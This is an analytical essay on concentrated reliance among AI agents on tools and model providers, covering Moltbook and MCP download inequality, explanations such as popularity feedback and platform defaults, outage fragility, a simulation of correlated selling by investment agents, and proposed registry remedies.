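Writing is more concentrated among AI agents on the forum Moltbook than among people on Reddit, though the comparison is rough. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) reports a Gini coefficient of 0.84 for how much each Moltbook account wrote, compared with 0.47 on Reddit. The most active Moltbook account produced 4,219 posts and comments in two weeks, and the most active Reddit user produced 216. These differences reflect how fast software can write more than which accounts other agents rely on.

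How concentrated attention on Moltbook appears depends on how it is measured. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Price and colleagues found that the top 1% of accounts received 97% of upvotes. One post had 886,840 upvotes, although only about 15,000 accounts posted or commented during the study. Moltbook claimed more than 1.5 million sign-ups, so the votes could have come from accounts that never posted or commented, or from a script. Excluding the top 16 accounts lowers the Gini coefficient for upvotes from 0.992 to 0.837.

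The earliest quarter of accounts received a median of 21 upvotes, and the latest quarter a median of one. Price and colleagues don't treat this as proof of preferential attachment, because the early accounts had more time to collect votes, faced less competition, and may have had better operators or help from the platform.

Communities are concentrated too. The ten largest contained 85.1% of all posts, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026).

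### Leaders that don't compete

The most-starred MCP servers mostly do different jobs. One edits 3D models in Blender, another works with code on GitHub, and a third passes designs from Figma to a model. The GitHub server's lead over the Blender server is not evidence of favouritism, because no agent chooses between them.

Differences in demand alone can produce a lot of concentration. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, with five interchangeable tools for each, and agents split their calls evenly among the five. The most common task gets twice as many calls as the second, three times as many as the third, and so on. The top 1% of tools then gets 19% of all calls and the top 10% gets 56%. That is close to the concentration on ClawHub, even though no tool in this example has an advantage over its rivals.

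The npm figures are well above this, but a steeper drop in demand from one task to the next could also explain them. The argument about lucky winners concerns concentration among interchangeable tools, which none of these studies reports. Blankenstein and colleagues did measure it in the laboratory, with single models choosing among five equivalent services.

### Four explanations

Popularity feedback is one possible explanation for whatever concentration remains among rivals. Experiments support several of its steps, but the public counts can't confirm that the whole loop operates. Rosenblat and colleagues attribute the concentration of stars partly to network effects and partly to practical utility, because developers prefer servers that solve problems nearly everyone has. They consider the pattern typical of developer tools, which suggests that it may arise without agents.

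Quality may explain much of the concentration. Official servers from commercial companies provide less than 5% of the tools in Stein's data but account for 58% of downloads. A company that runs a service can usually fix its server sooner than an outsider can, so a preference for official servers is sensible. The preference could also reflect trust in a famous name. But a server can succeed without coming from the company that owns the product, since independent developers built the Figma and Blender servers in the top ten.

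A preference shared by similar models can concentrate calls if a few companies' models run most agents. *PPC Land's France flags lock-in risk*, a trade-press account of an advisory opinion by the French competition authority, reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have a combined share of 84% among AI agents. The effective number of agent providers would then be at most about four. If their models favour the same tool, as models from different companies often did in the laboratory, most calls will go to it.

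The fourth explanation is that platform owners control the defaults. Suppose an assistant comes with its maker's calendar already connected. When a user asks it to arrange a meeting, it uses that calendar without searching a registry or comparing counts. It will use a rival calendar only if the user finds the rival's connector, installs it and grants access. The maker's calendar can therefore dominate even if it is neither better nor initially more popular.

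*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises a report on this risk from the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Google, Microsoft and Meta have all released personal agents that draw on the companies' existing products. Colville lists 29 Google products around Gemini and 18 Microsoft products around Copilot, and argues that many of them steer users towards the company's own services. Such a company could charge merchants high commissions or favour advertisers.

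The products and connections exist, but the monopoly they are predicted to produce is still a forecast. The major companies began releasing these personal agents only in mid-2026. A white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) emphasises the intense rivalry among assistants and suggests that they may displace existing gateways such as general-purpose search. Both views could be right if competition among assistants remained strong while each one favoured its owner's services.

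The four explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | What should shift shares | Who should lead in separate ecosystems |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity feedback | Changing or hiding the counts | Different tools, if the feedback is strong and the tools are similar |
| Quality | A tool becoming better, worse or more expensive | The same tool wherever users have the same needs |
| Shared preference | A new model, or a reworded description | The same tool wherever agents run on similar models |
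| Platform control | A change of default | Each owner's product on its own platform |

Platform control and feedback can also work together. For example, being a platform's default could bring a calendar tool millions of users. Their use would raise its visible user count, and agents elsewhere would start to prefer it. The initial lead would come from platform control and later growth from feedback.

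### The case for dispersal

Agents could also make reliance less concentrated. A person choosing a weather service may read only two or three descriptions because reading takes time, but an agent can read fifty in seconds and test several of the services on a day whose weather is already known. Switching is also easy for an agent, because it has no interface to relearn and a common protocol lets it send the next call to another provider. New competitors are easy to build, too. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of the MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. If an unknown service is slightly better or cheaper, agents should find it quickly.

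*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that lower search costs and better information can both intensify competition. There are hints of this in Composio's rankings, where five of the ten most-used paid tools that need no setup are in one category, web data and search. At least several rivals in that category have customers, though the rankings don't show how much their usage differs.

Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets*, model how low search costs could protect unlucky newcomers. Customers arrive one at a time, can see what earlier customers found, and can pay to inspect firms before buying. If a firm's early results are bad enough, nobody inspects it again, so it never gets a chance to improve its reputation.

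For example, suppose a suitable service is worth 80 cents to a user, and checking whether a service is suitable costs 20 cents. A check is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 25%. If users start out considering all success rates equally likely, they give a new service a 50% chance, and two failures in a row lower this to 25%. A service that suits half of all users has a one-in-four chance of failing with the first two, after which nobody tries it. If an agent can check for 2 cents, users would give up only if the service failed with the first 38 users, which practically never happens.

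Lucier and colleagues prove that in their model, if inspection gets cheaper and still covers the same features, at least as many firms survive in the long run and customers do at least as well. They also simulated 15 firms and 5,000 customers. At the lowest inspection costs, nearly all the firms survived. At higher costs, most of the firms that dropped out were worth inspecting but had had bad luck early on. These results are the strongest reason to expect agents to correct the effects of early luck instead of amplifying them.

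But the survivors can still get uneven shares of use, because customers who share the same information will often try the same firm first. If five services each suit a random half of users, and everyone tries them in the same order, the first gets 52% of the use and the others get 26, 13, 6 and 3%. The effective number of services is 2.8. If all five suit nearly everyone, almost every user stops at the first. Easy search can help a good tool overcome an undeserved bad reputation, but an agent still has little reason to look past the leader when the tools are interchangeable.

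More thorough inspection can also backfire if later customers learn only that a firm failed. A tool that fails one user's language requirement then looks the same as one that fails everybody. In the simulations with the deepest inspection, an average of 13.3 of the 15 firms survived when the market recorded which requirement had failed, compared with 6.7 when it recorded only the overall result. An install count is even less detailed because it doesn't record rejections.

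Sellers may also respond to cheap search. *Subsidizing Sequential Search* (2026) models a market in which firms can buy tokens from a platform and give them to a customer's agent to pay for inspecting their products. In the model, cheaper tokens lead to more inspections and more successful matches. In a real market, however, an established provider might be able to afford more inspections than a newcomer.

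Agents also have to use their ability to search, but in Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, most models contacted only a few businesses even when they had a hundred to choose from. *An Economy of AI Agents* suggests that systematic distortions in agents' choices could change which products sell, and that congestion from many agents searching at once could cancel the gains from easier search.

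Easy switching can move concentration to another layer. MindsDB, one of the ten most-starred servers, lets developers query competing databases through one interface. This makes each database easier to replace, but the agent now relies on MindsDB.

### Data that would tell the explanations apart

Researchers would need weekly counts of calls to each tool, grouped by task so that they could compare tools that do the same job. For each call, they would also need to know which model made it, whether the tool was a default, which popularity signals the agent saw and whether the call succeeded. Rosenblat and colleagues propose that popular servers report their usage, access refusals and rate limits, which would provide some of this data.

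Researchers could test for feedback using the skills.sh instruction to prefer skills with at least 1,000 installs. A skill with 1,010 installs is unlikely to be much better than one with 990, and neither a model's tendency to favor certain descriptions nor a platform's defaults should change at that number. If weekly installs jump when skills pass 1,000, agents or their users are probably responding to the count. Researchers would have to check for an unusual cluster of skills just above 1,000, which could mean that developers had inflated their counts to reach it.

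New model releases can help test whether shared preferences explain concentration. If a release changes which tool leads, agents that adopt the new model should switch at about the same time, while agents on other models should not. Amplifying's surveys of coding agents found that the leading tool changed between some model versions, but they measured responses to test requests, not calls in everyday use.

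Regulation could provide a test of platform control. The European economic think tank Bruegel (2026) describes draft measures from April 2026 that would make Google open Android to rival AI services under the EU's Digital Markets Act. *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?* discusses a screen where users choose their AI agent, another possible requirement under the same law. If such a screen appeared only in Europe, researchers could compare how calls to the platform owner's services changed there and elsewhere. A relative fall in Europe would suggest that defaults affect which services agents call. No change would be harder to interpret, because users might pick the familiar assistant anyway.

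Researchers could test whether quality explains the concentration by giving rival tools the same tasks without revealing the tools' names or counts. Quality is the more likely explanation if use follows measured performance and a leader that gets worse soon loses calls. Feedback becomes more plausible if two tools perform equally well for months but the one with the higher count keeps growing faster, provided that both have similar descriptions and neither is a default.

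Some of this work could start now. Stein has monthly downloads for 16 months, enough to check whether the leading servers stay the same. But while Xiong and Zhang were studying ClawHub, its public archive of skill files became inaccessible and the site stopped providing the text of comments. Researchers who want to follow a registry over time will have to save dated copies themselves.

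## When concentrated reliance makes a system fragile

Even if agents send most of their calls to a few services, the ecosystem is not necessarily fragile. When all services are equally reliable, concentration makes outages rarer and larger but doesn't change the average number of agents affected by outages. Whether that is worse depends mainly on whether agents can switch to something else. Using more services gives no protection against a failure that takes all of them down together.

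### The same average, larger swings

Suppose each of the five weather services is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average, ten of the thousand agents have no forecast at any given moment, no matter which services they use. If they all use A, all thousand lose their forecasts at once 1% of the time. If they split evenly, at least one service is down about 5% of the time, but each outage usually affects only 200 agents.

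The variance of the share of agents affected measures this difference. Let p be the probability that a service is down, H the sum of the squared shares (which is one divided by the effective number), and r the correlation between the failures of any two services. The average share affected is p, and

variance = p(1 − p) × [H + r(1 − H)].

The share affected is the combined share of the services that are down. A service with share s contributes s² × p(1 − p) to the variance of the share affected, and these terms add up to H × p(1 − p). Each ordered pair of different services also contributes r × p(1 − p) times the product of their shares. Because all the shares sum to 1, the products of shares add up to 1 − H.

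For five services, H is 1/5 if calls are split evenly and averages 1/3 if they follow a Pólya urn. The table gives the standard deviation of the share affected, in percentage points, when each service is down 1% of the time.

| How agents divide their calls | H | Independent failures (r = 0) | Correlated failures (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly among very many services | near 0 | near 0 | 7.0 |
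| Evenly among five | 1/5 | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| As in a Pólya urn with five services | 1/3 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| All on one service | 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

If failures are independent, replacing an even split with a typical urn raises the variance by two thirds and the standard deviation by a little under a third.

The standard deviation understates how much concentration raises the risk of very large outages. With shares of 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5%, at least half of the agents lose their forecasts whenever A is down, which is 1% of the time. With an even split, three of the five services would have to be down together for that to happen, which is the case about 0.001% of the time.

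### Shared causes

In practice, services often fail together. The five weather services might buy their data from one supplier, run in the same data centre or use the same faulty code library. When failures are rare, r is roughly the fraction of a service's downtime that comes from causes it shares with the others. If the data supplier causes half of each service's downtime, r is about 0.5.

At r = 0.5, the term in square brackets is 0.60 for an even split and 0.67 for a typical urn, so the extra concentration adds only 11% to the variance. Adding more services can't bring the variance below r × p(1 − p), however evenly agents use them. With r at 0.5, even a hundred weather services would behave like at most two independent ones. The supplier would be down about 0.5% of the time, and every agent would then lose its forecast, whichever service it had chosen.

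An even spread of calls across tools can therefore hide complete dependence on a layer beneath them, such as the model that runs the agents or the computers that run the model. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* reports that the Bank of England's AI Consortium discussed the concentration of providers and attributed it to the nature of AI provision, particularly in models and computing, where alternatives can be scarce. Funcas' *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026) reports that the top three external providers supply 44% of the third-party AI models that UK financial institutions use, up from 18% in 2022. These figures come from a 2024 source, so the current share may differ.

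The European Central Bank (ECB) addressed this kind of shared dependence in November 2026. *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026) examines how banks and asset managers use AI. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper finds that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even if they use it for different tasks. For example, a bank might use a model to assess borrowers while an investment fund uses the same model for research. A researcher who compared only tools that do the same job would miss this connection.

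EconoTimes also reports that financial institutions can be exposed indirectly, through companies whose businesses AI is changing. The paper calls for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers. Its evidence includes surveys and material from banks and investment funds, which can show how widely institutions share a technology but not how often it will fail. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which includes the paper as a special feature, warns more broadly that heavy reliance on a few outside providers increases operational risk for private firms and public authorities.

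### When one large outage is worse than several small ones

If the harm from an outage is proportional to the share of agents affected, expected harm depends only on the average share affected, so concentration among equally reliable services does not increase it. Concentration matters if harm grows faster than the share affected. If harm is the square of that share, for example, expected harm is the square of the average share plus the variance. With independent failures, this is 0.0021 for an even split among five services, 0.0034 for a typical urn and 0.0100 for a single service, nearly five times the figure for an even split.

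Harm can grow this way because unaffected users often make up for affected ones. If one delivery company's agents lose their forecasts and its vans get stuck in a storm, its rivals can deliver some of its parcels, but they can't do that if their vans are stuck too.

A failure does less harm when agents can switch to a substitute. If 90% of A's 500 agents can switch within seconds, A's failure leaves only 50 without a forecast. The same number would lose their forecasts if E, which handles 5% of the calls, failed and nobody could switch. A payment service or calendar is harder to replace than a weather lookup because the provider holds the user's account and data.

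Switching also requires spare capacity elsewhere. Suppose every service can handle 50% more agents than it usually has. If the thousand agents are split evenly and A fails, its 200 agents can spread out over the other four services. Each of those then has 250 agents, below its limit of 300. But if A had half of all agents, 500 would need a new service, and the other four together could take only 250 more. At least 250 agents would go without a forecast, and if overloaded services crash, all thousand could go without one.

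To replace a service with share s, its rivals need spare capacity equal to s/(1 − s) of their normal load.

| Share of the failed service | Spare capacity its rivals need |
|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

The larger a service's share, the less its rivals can help when it fails, even if they do exactly the same job. Rivals with few customers in normal times have little reason to pay for all the idle capacity they would need to take over its work.

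Even when agents are split equally between services, fallbacks can fail if all the agents pick the same one. Suppose A fails and its 200 agents all move to B, because they run on the same model or follow the same ranking. B now has 400 agents and a limit of 300, so it crashes. Its 400 agents all move to C, which then has 600 and crashes, and then D and E crash the same way. All of them crash even though the four remaining services had more than enough capacity for everyone when A failed. The models in the *BiasBusters* experiments often favoured the same tool, so they might also share a second choice, although the experiments did not include outages.

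### Losing the hubs

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, tested how networks with hubs respond to failures. They simulated two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One had links placed at random, so most nodes had a similar number. The other grew by preferential attachment and had a few very well-connected hubs. They then removed nodes, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured the average number of links on the shortest path between two remaining nodes.

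| | Random links | Preferential attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Path length after losing 5% of nodes at random | longer | unchanged |
| Path length after losing the 5% best connected | longer, by about as much as with random losses | doubled |
| Random losses at which the network falls apart | about 28% | no clear threshold |
| Losses of the best-connected nodes at which it falls apart | about 28% | about 18% |

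Most nodes in the hub network had only a few links, so random removal rarely hit a hub, and losing a minor node hardly affected the other nodes. The hubs also gave the network shorter paths initially, but so many of those paths ran through the hubs that removing the hubs did far more damage. In a smaller example with 130 nodes, the five best-connected nodes had direct links to more than 60% of the network, compared with 27% when links were random.

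Maps of real networks gave similar results. On a map of 6,209 networks that made up the internet, removing 2.5% at random left the average path length unchanged. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled it, and the map fell apart once about the best-connected 3% were gone. A sample of 325,729 web pages fell apart after losing its best-connected 6.7%. These are still large losses, since 3% of the internet map is nearly 190 networks.

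Downloads of MCP servers are similarly lopsided. If 13 of the roughly 1,300 servers on npm failed at random, there would be an 88% chance that none was among the 13 most downloaded. In that case, the failed servers would account for about 0.2% of downloads on average. If those top 13 failed together, they would account for 79%.

Hubs can fail together even without a deliberate attack. For example, a surge in demand affects the busiest services first. Attackers also have more to gain from compromising a tool with a million users than one with ten.

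These network results apply only partly to agents and tools. Albert and colleagues measured whether paths remained between nodes, which matters when work passes through a chain of agents or when many agents use one gateway to reach different databases. An agent that calls a weather service needs only its own link to that service. *Network Robustness Revisited* (2022) notes that the robustness of hub networks to random failures is widely known, but the caveats have received much less attention.

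However, the simulated networks didn't respond to losses. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review that covers the same result, notes that robustness almost always has a dynamic component but considers only the pattern of links. Real agents can find new services after a failure, which makes their network sturdier than the simulations suggest, but they can also overload those services and make it weaker. A hub can also do damage while it is still working, as when central agents spread false claims in Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks.

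### Whether popular services fail less often

The variance formula assumes that every service is equally reliable, but a popular one may fail less often because it can afford better engineering.

If a single hub were down 0.2% of the time instead of 1%, the average number of agents affected would fall from ten to two in a thousand. The standard deviation would be about the same as if the agents were split evenly among five independent services, each down 1% of the time. If half of those services' downtime came from a shared cause, the hub would match their standard deviation even if it were down 0.6% of the time. Depending on one very reliable service can therefore be safer by both measures than spreading calls over several less reliable ones.

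The hub would still leave everyone without a forecast for about 17 hours a year, whereas five independent services would almost never all be down at once. That trade-off would be worthwhile for most uses of a weather forecast, but not for something that must never stop everywhere at once, such as an emergency dispatch system.

A popular service's users also find its bugs sooner, but about as many calls go wrong first as at a less popular service. Suppose one in 10,000 calls affected by a bug leads someone to notice and report it. If a bug affects every call, users will take about 20 days to find it at A, which handles 500 calls a day, and about 200 days at E, which handles 50. In both cases, around 10,000 calls go wrong first. The advantage of a single service is that it has only one set of bugs. If five services have one such bug each, about 50,000 calls will go wrong before users have found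 them all.

A hub stays reliable only if its owner keeps investing in it. If users can't easily leave, the owner can save money by letting reliability slip. Comparing the failure rates of popular and obscure tools that do the same job would show how often the popular ones are more reliable. Even a very reliable service can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its engineering.

### A suspension by government order

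In mid-June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all customers worldwide from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models at the time. *The case for keeping your AI options open* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the department acted over national security concerns and the suspension lasted almost three weeks. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for about nine hours a year, so the suspension equaled more than 50 years of downtime at that rate. A customer who judged the risk of losing access from the provider's past outages would have greatly underestimated it.

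The order was closer to the targeted removal of hubs than to a random failure, because it applied to the company's most advanced models. A business that kept Mythos 5 as a backup for Fable 5 lost both at once, while a backup from another company would have stayed available. For this kind of event, the number of models a business can use matters less than the number of companies, and perhaps governments, that control them.

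The suspension reached every customer of the two models, but it is hard to tell how much harm it did because Dunham doesn't say how many businesses were affected or what they lost. Both models were new, so many customers could probably return to the ones they had used before. Dunham's main interviewee, Michael Pelosi, manages the Canadian business of Cohere, a competitor of Anthropic with an interest in warning customers about depending on it. Pelosi also said that businesses and governments are only beginning to use AI for heavy work. If so, a similar order in a few years could cause far more disruption.

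The case is evidence that one decision can remove a component from all its users at once. The order applied regardless of why customers had chosen the models, so the case is not evidence of a rich-get-richer process.

### Agents that sell at the same time

Agents can also cause harm together while every service is working. The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), a report on a speech by ECB President Christine Lagarde, describes the risk that firms relying on similar AI models will react in the same way. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated this risk for agents that manage people's investments. The simulated agents held very similar views and all sold at once, but their similar views were not the reason.

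Each client in the simulation has an agent that forms a view of 20 large US stocks, decides how much of each to hold, checks the client's risk and trades. The underlying stock returns come from real daily data for 1990 to 2022. The agents' trades also move prices, roughly in proportion to the square root of their unfilled orders. In the main version, agents manage 5% of the market.

Kohli set the providers' shares from figures for chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%. This gives an H of 0.66. Earlier research suggested a correlation of about 0.48 between the views of models from different providers. The formula for the swings in the agents' combined view has the same form as the one for outages, so the term in square brackets is

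0.66 + 0.48 × (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.82.

Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in each agent's view comes from the client's own circumstances. This part averages out over many clients. Multiplying 0.82 by the remaining 60% gives 0.49, so millions of agents behave like about two independent decision-makers (1/0.49). If the agents were spread evenly over a very large number of providers, that number would rise only to 3.5, because the models would still tend to agree.

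Kohli measured market-wide selling by how far the agents' trades moved the whole market over five days, using the fall that only 1% of these periods exceeded. That fall was 0.6% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.4% when they managed 5% and 2.2% at 15%. Concentrating the agents on fewer providers made little difference. When agents acted more strongly on their views, the fall was smaller with a single provider (1.4%) than with completely independent views (2.1%).

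Agents' views about companies mostly lead them to swap one stock for another. If they all like the same company, they buy its shares and sell others to pay for them. The whole market falls when agents cut their total stock holdings together, which automatic risk rules make them do. In the simulation, half of the agents reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile than a set target, and 30% halve them after a client's portfolio has lost more than 15%. The agents check these rules every day using the same risk model, and they trade immediately.

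Kohli compared the AI agents with a traditional automated adviser that had the same views but reviewed each client only once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. The agents caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large.

Provider concentration did matter when one provider's model was wrong. Kohli made all the agents on one provider too pessimistic for five days. The market fell by up to 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the agents, 0.67% when it had 40% and 0.19% when it had 10%, so the fall grew more slowly than the provider's share. One such error at each of ten equal providers, at different times, would cause falls totalling 1.9%, whereas the same error at all ten together produced a fall of about 1.3%. By this measure, one large failure is less harmful than the same failures spread out. It could still be worse if a large enough fall forced indebted investors to sell.

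Kohli also tested several remedies. The table shows how each one changed the measure of market-wide selling when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Remedy | Change (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0 |
| More of each view based on the client's circumstances | +6 |
| Strong random noise added to each agent's view | +12 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24 |
| A cap on agents' trading when their total orders get too large | −35 |
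| Different risk settings for different clients | −52 |
| Slower trades, the cap and different risk settings together | −63 |

Dividing the agents among ten providers had no measurable effect. Adding noise made things worse because agents traded far more, which cost clients the equivalent of about 2.3% a year. The combined remedy had no measurable cost to clients and reduced selling by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. The cap restricted trading on 15% of days when used alone, but on fewer than 1% as part of the combination. The combination also roughly halved the fall when every provider's model was wrong, a shared failure that using more providers can't prevent.

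The best remedy depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, giving them different settings cut market-wide selling by 65%, while slower trading cut it by 19%. Different settings helped because all the agents were reacting to the same volatility, and now they reacted at different levels. When every agent had a loss limit, slower trading cut selling by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect. Loss limits cause large, sudden sales, and spreading these out over time reduced the price falls that would have triggered more of them.

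Selling at the same time was not always harmful. Kohli replayed past crises with agents managing 10% of the market. In the 2020 replay, the agents made a 40% fall nearly nine percentage points deeper, but only two and a half points deeper with the combined remedy. In the slower crash of 2008, they sold early and began buying again before the market reached its lowest point, so that low was about one and a half points higher than it was without them.

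The finding that more providers don't help depends partly on the simulation's design. Each agent aims for a set overall level of stock holdings, so its views mainly affect which stocks it picks. If a shared model led its users to leave the stock market, the provider's share would matter, as it did when one model's views became too pessimistic. The simulation also has no other investors who buy strategically when agents sell, or who sell first because they expect the agents to sell.

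Kohli's agents follow fixed rules, and actual language models might act together less reliably. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used simulations to compare language models with Q-learning algorithms, which learn from the rewards their actions bring. The Q-learning algorithms coordinated closely but were prone to something like a bank run. The language models were less prone to runs but behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. Two firms using AI could therefore react very differently in a crisis, though a fixed risk rule could make them react alike even if their models disagreed.

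In another test, Kohli generated 240 economies with different settings and tried to use data from the first half of each to predict market-wide selling in the second half. The concentration of providers had no predictive value. An index based on the agents' total trading, market volatility and how strongly trades moved prices explained 56% of the variation in selling across the economies set aside for testing.

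For tools, the closest equivalent to a shared risk rule is a shared fallback rule. If every agent gives up on a service after three failed calls and moves to the next one on the same list, an outage will send all the agents using that service to the same replacement together, whichever models they run on. Data on normal use would not reveal this, because the agents could be spread evenly across services before the outage.

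## Ways to weaken the feedback or limit the damage

An intervention can change the popularity signal that agents see, the rule they use to choose, or what happens when a popular service fails. Hiding counts and choosing at random both reduce the role of luck, but they also discard information about quality. Ranking tools by measured performance uses that information better, but it can concentrate use even more in the long run. Backups and supervision leave the concentration in place and are meant to limit the harm it does.

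### Hiding counts and shuffling lists

A registry could stop showing agents its download counts. The song experiment in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* also tests this change. Sorting the list by count raised the average divergence from independent choice by 65% compared with shuffling it. A registry that shuffled its list but left the counts visible would therefore remove only about two fifths of the effect. Hiding the counts removes this feedback entirely, but the models would still share favourites.

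Shuffling works better against position bias. If a registry lists two identical tools in a new random order for each search, each tool gets half the calls on average, even if every agent prefers whichever is listed first. Blankenstein and colleagues point out that shuffling can't correct a preference for a particular service.

Shuffling everything is impractical when thousands of tools match a search and the agent sees only five. *Shuffling a Stacked Deck* argues for randomising part of a search engine's ranking, so that good new pages have a chance to be seen. It cites a simulation in which a good page took more than 60 times as long to become widely known when people relied heavily on popularity ranking as when they found pages by browsing. A tool registry could fill four places on its shortlist as usual and give the fifth to a random match. If fifty services matched and agents chose evenly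 from the shortlist, each of the other 46 would get about 43 of every 10,000 calls. A provider could exploit this by registering the same service many times, so the registry would have to detect duplicates.

Sellers can also write popularity claims into their own descriptions. Wang recommends that registries hide sales text from agents and list each tool's limits in separate fields. In tests where the praised tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, GPT-5.4 nano picked the adequate tool 49% of the time from ordinary descriptions. Putting the limits in fields but keeping the praise raised this to 75%, and also removing the praise raised it to 88%. With ordinary descriptions and no praise, the model did almost as well (84%), so the fields helped mainly by reducing the effect of praise. A seller could still enter false limits, but a registry can test a claim about file size more easily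 than a claim that a tool is world-class.

Labels and warnings were less dependable. In an exploratory experiment with five models, a "Sponsored" label reduced how often four of them chose the tool with more sales text by 26 to 34 percentage points, but had no clear effect on DeepSeek-V3. A warning in the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners changed only Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices, by 12 points.

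### What a hidden count would have told the agent

Install counts can protect users. Suppose 2% of the skills in a registry are malicious, but only 0.1% of those with more than 1,000 installs, because earlier users reported most of the malicious ones. An agent that ignores popularity is then twenty times as likely to pick a malicious skill as one that picks only popular skills. The registry could show the results of security scans instead of install counts, though a scan may miss something that a thousand users would notice.

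A site could cap the displayed number of reviews, showing "100+" for every larger number, and lose little information about quality. In the earlier hotel example, a rating of 4.7 stars implied a true average of 4.65 after a hundred reviews and 4.69 after a thousand. Above the cap, α would be zero, so the count would no longer give one established hotel an advantage over another. Newcomers would still be at a disadvantage, and cheating would be easier, because a seller would need only a hundred fake reviews to match the market leader's displayed count. Capped counts appear to be untested on agents.

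### Ranking by measured performance

If popularity is only a stand-in for quality, a registry could rank tools by quality directly, for example by the fraction of calls that succeed. Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2015), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, analysed such a ranking in a model where customers try a product before deciding whether to buy it. The chance that the next purchase is product i is proportional to

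vᵢ × qᵢ × (Aᵢ + dᵢ).

vᵢ is the visibility of the product's place in the list, qᵢ is the chance that someone who tries it buys it, Aᵢ is its initial appeal and dᵢ is its number of purchases so far. This is linear feedback weighted by visibility and quality. Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that if the list always ranks products from best to worst, the best product's share approaches 100%, however low its initial appeal.

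List order greatly affects how fast a better service pulls ahead. With linear feedback alone, the use of a service that is 10% better than its rival has to grow 2,048-fold before the ratio of its use to the rival's doubles. If the better service is also listed where it is twice as visible, its weight is 2.2 to the rival's 1, and its use has to grow only about 3.6-fold. Sorting by popularity gives the same boost to whichever service is ahead. A worse service with a clear lead then has a weight of 2 to the better one's 1.1 and will probably stay ahead for good.

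In the study's simulations of a 50-song market, ranking songs by quality always gave the best song the most downloads, and its total varied little across 400 runs. *Measuring and Optimizing Cultural Markets* (2014) examines a more complex ranking that maximises expected downloads at each step. That ranking added almost no unpredictability in one setting but noticeably more in another, so using quality information does not guarantee a predictable market.

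Ranking tools by quality addresses the argument's fourth premise, that the winners are partly arbitrary. But it can still give the best tool a monopoly, and it could worsen the fragility described in the fifth premise. It can also create arbitrary winners. If two services are equally good and the registry always lists the same one first, that one eventually gets all the use. A registry would need about 3,400 recorded calls to each service to distinguish a 96% success rate from a 95% one. It should therefore randomize the order of services when the data can't distinguish their quality.

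Abeliuk and colleagues tested quality ranking on 1,621 people, who each picked one of ten science stories, read it and decided whether to recommend it. The researchers presented the list in four ways and tested each way in four parallel worlds of about 100 people. They measured a story's quality by the fraction of its readers who recommended it.

| Order of the list | Popularity shown | Gini coefficient | Average share of the top story (per cent) |
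|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | yes | 0.57 | 50 |
| By quality | yes | 0.52 | 35 |
| By quality | no | 0.45 | 27 |
| Random | no | 0.35 | 19 |

Under popularity ranking, each world had a different top story, and in two worlds it was one of the weaker ones. Under quality ranking with popularity shown, only two stories came first in any world, and both were good. The worlds also differed significantly less from one another. Use was less concentrated than under popularity ranking, but the worlds were far too small to show whether a monopoly would form. The small number of recommendations also inflates all four Gini coefficients. Even if 40 recommendations fell at random on ten equally good stories, the expected coefficient would be about 0.25.

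The experiment estimated quality from all 16 worlds together, whereas a registry has only its own records, which contain little about tools that few agents have tried. The registry also needs the agents' hosts to report whether calls succeeded. Providers could game the ranking by generating fake successful calls, or by recognising the registry's test calls and handling them with extra care. No comparable experiment has tested ranking by quality with populations of agents.

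### Filtering for adequate tools, then choosing at random

Blankenstein and colleagues propose changing how the tool is chosen instead. A small model, Qwen3-14B, reads the request and the candidate tools and lists those that can do the job. The software then picks one from the list at random and gives only that tool to the agent. A tool's popularity can influence the choice only if it affects which tools the model lists.

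The filter was tested on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools, of which two to five were adequate. Almost every tool it kept could do the job (precision 0.996), and it kept about 89% of the adequate tools (recall 0.886). It returned exactly the right set for 69% of requests.

Dropping adequate tools matters most when there are few alternatives. When two tools were adequate, the filter never kept an unsuitable one, but in 46% of cases it dropped one of the two, leaving the random draw only one tool to choose from. If the filter tends to drop the same tool, that tool's provider is no better off than before.

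Even so, the remedy greatly reduced bias in tests with GPT-4.1 mini. The total variation distance from an equal split fell from 0.338 to 0.108 across services and from 0.422 to 0.079 across list positions. One weather service still got less than its share, perhaps because the model had trouble using it. Simpler adjustments helped much less. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2 lowered the average of the two distances only from 0.350 to 0.285, and rewording the system prompt changed which tools the model favoured without removing the bias.

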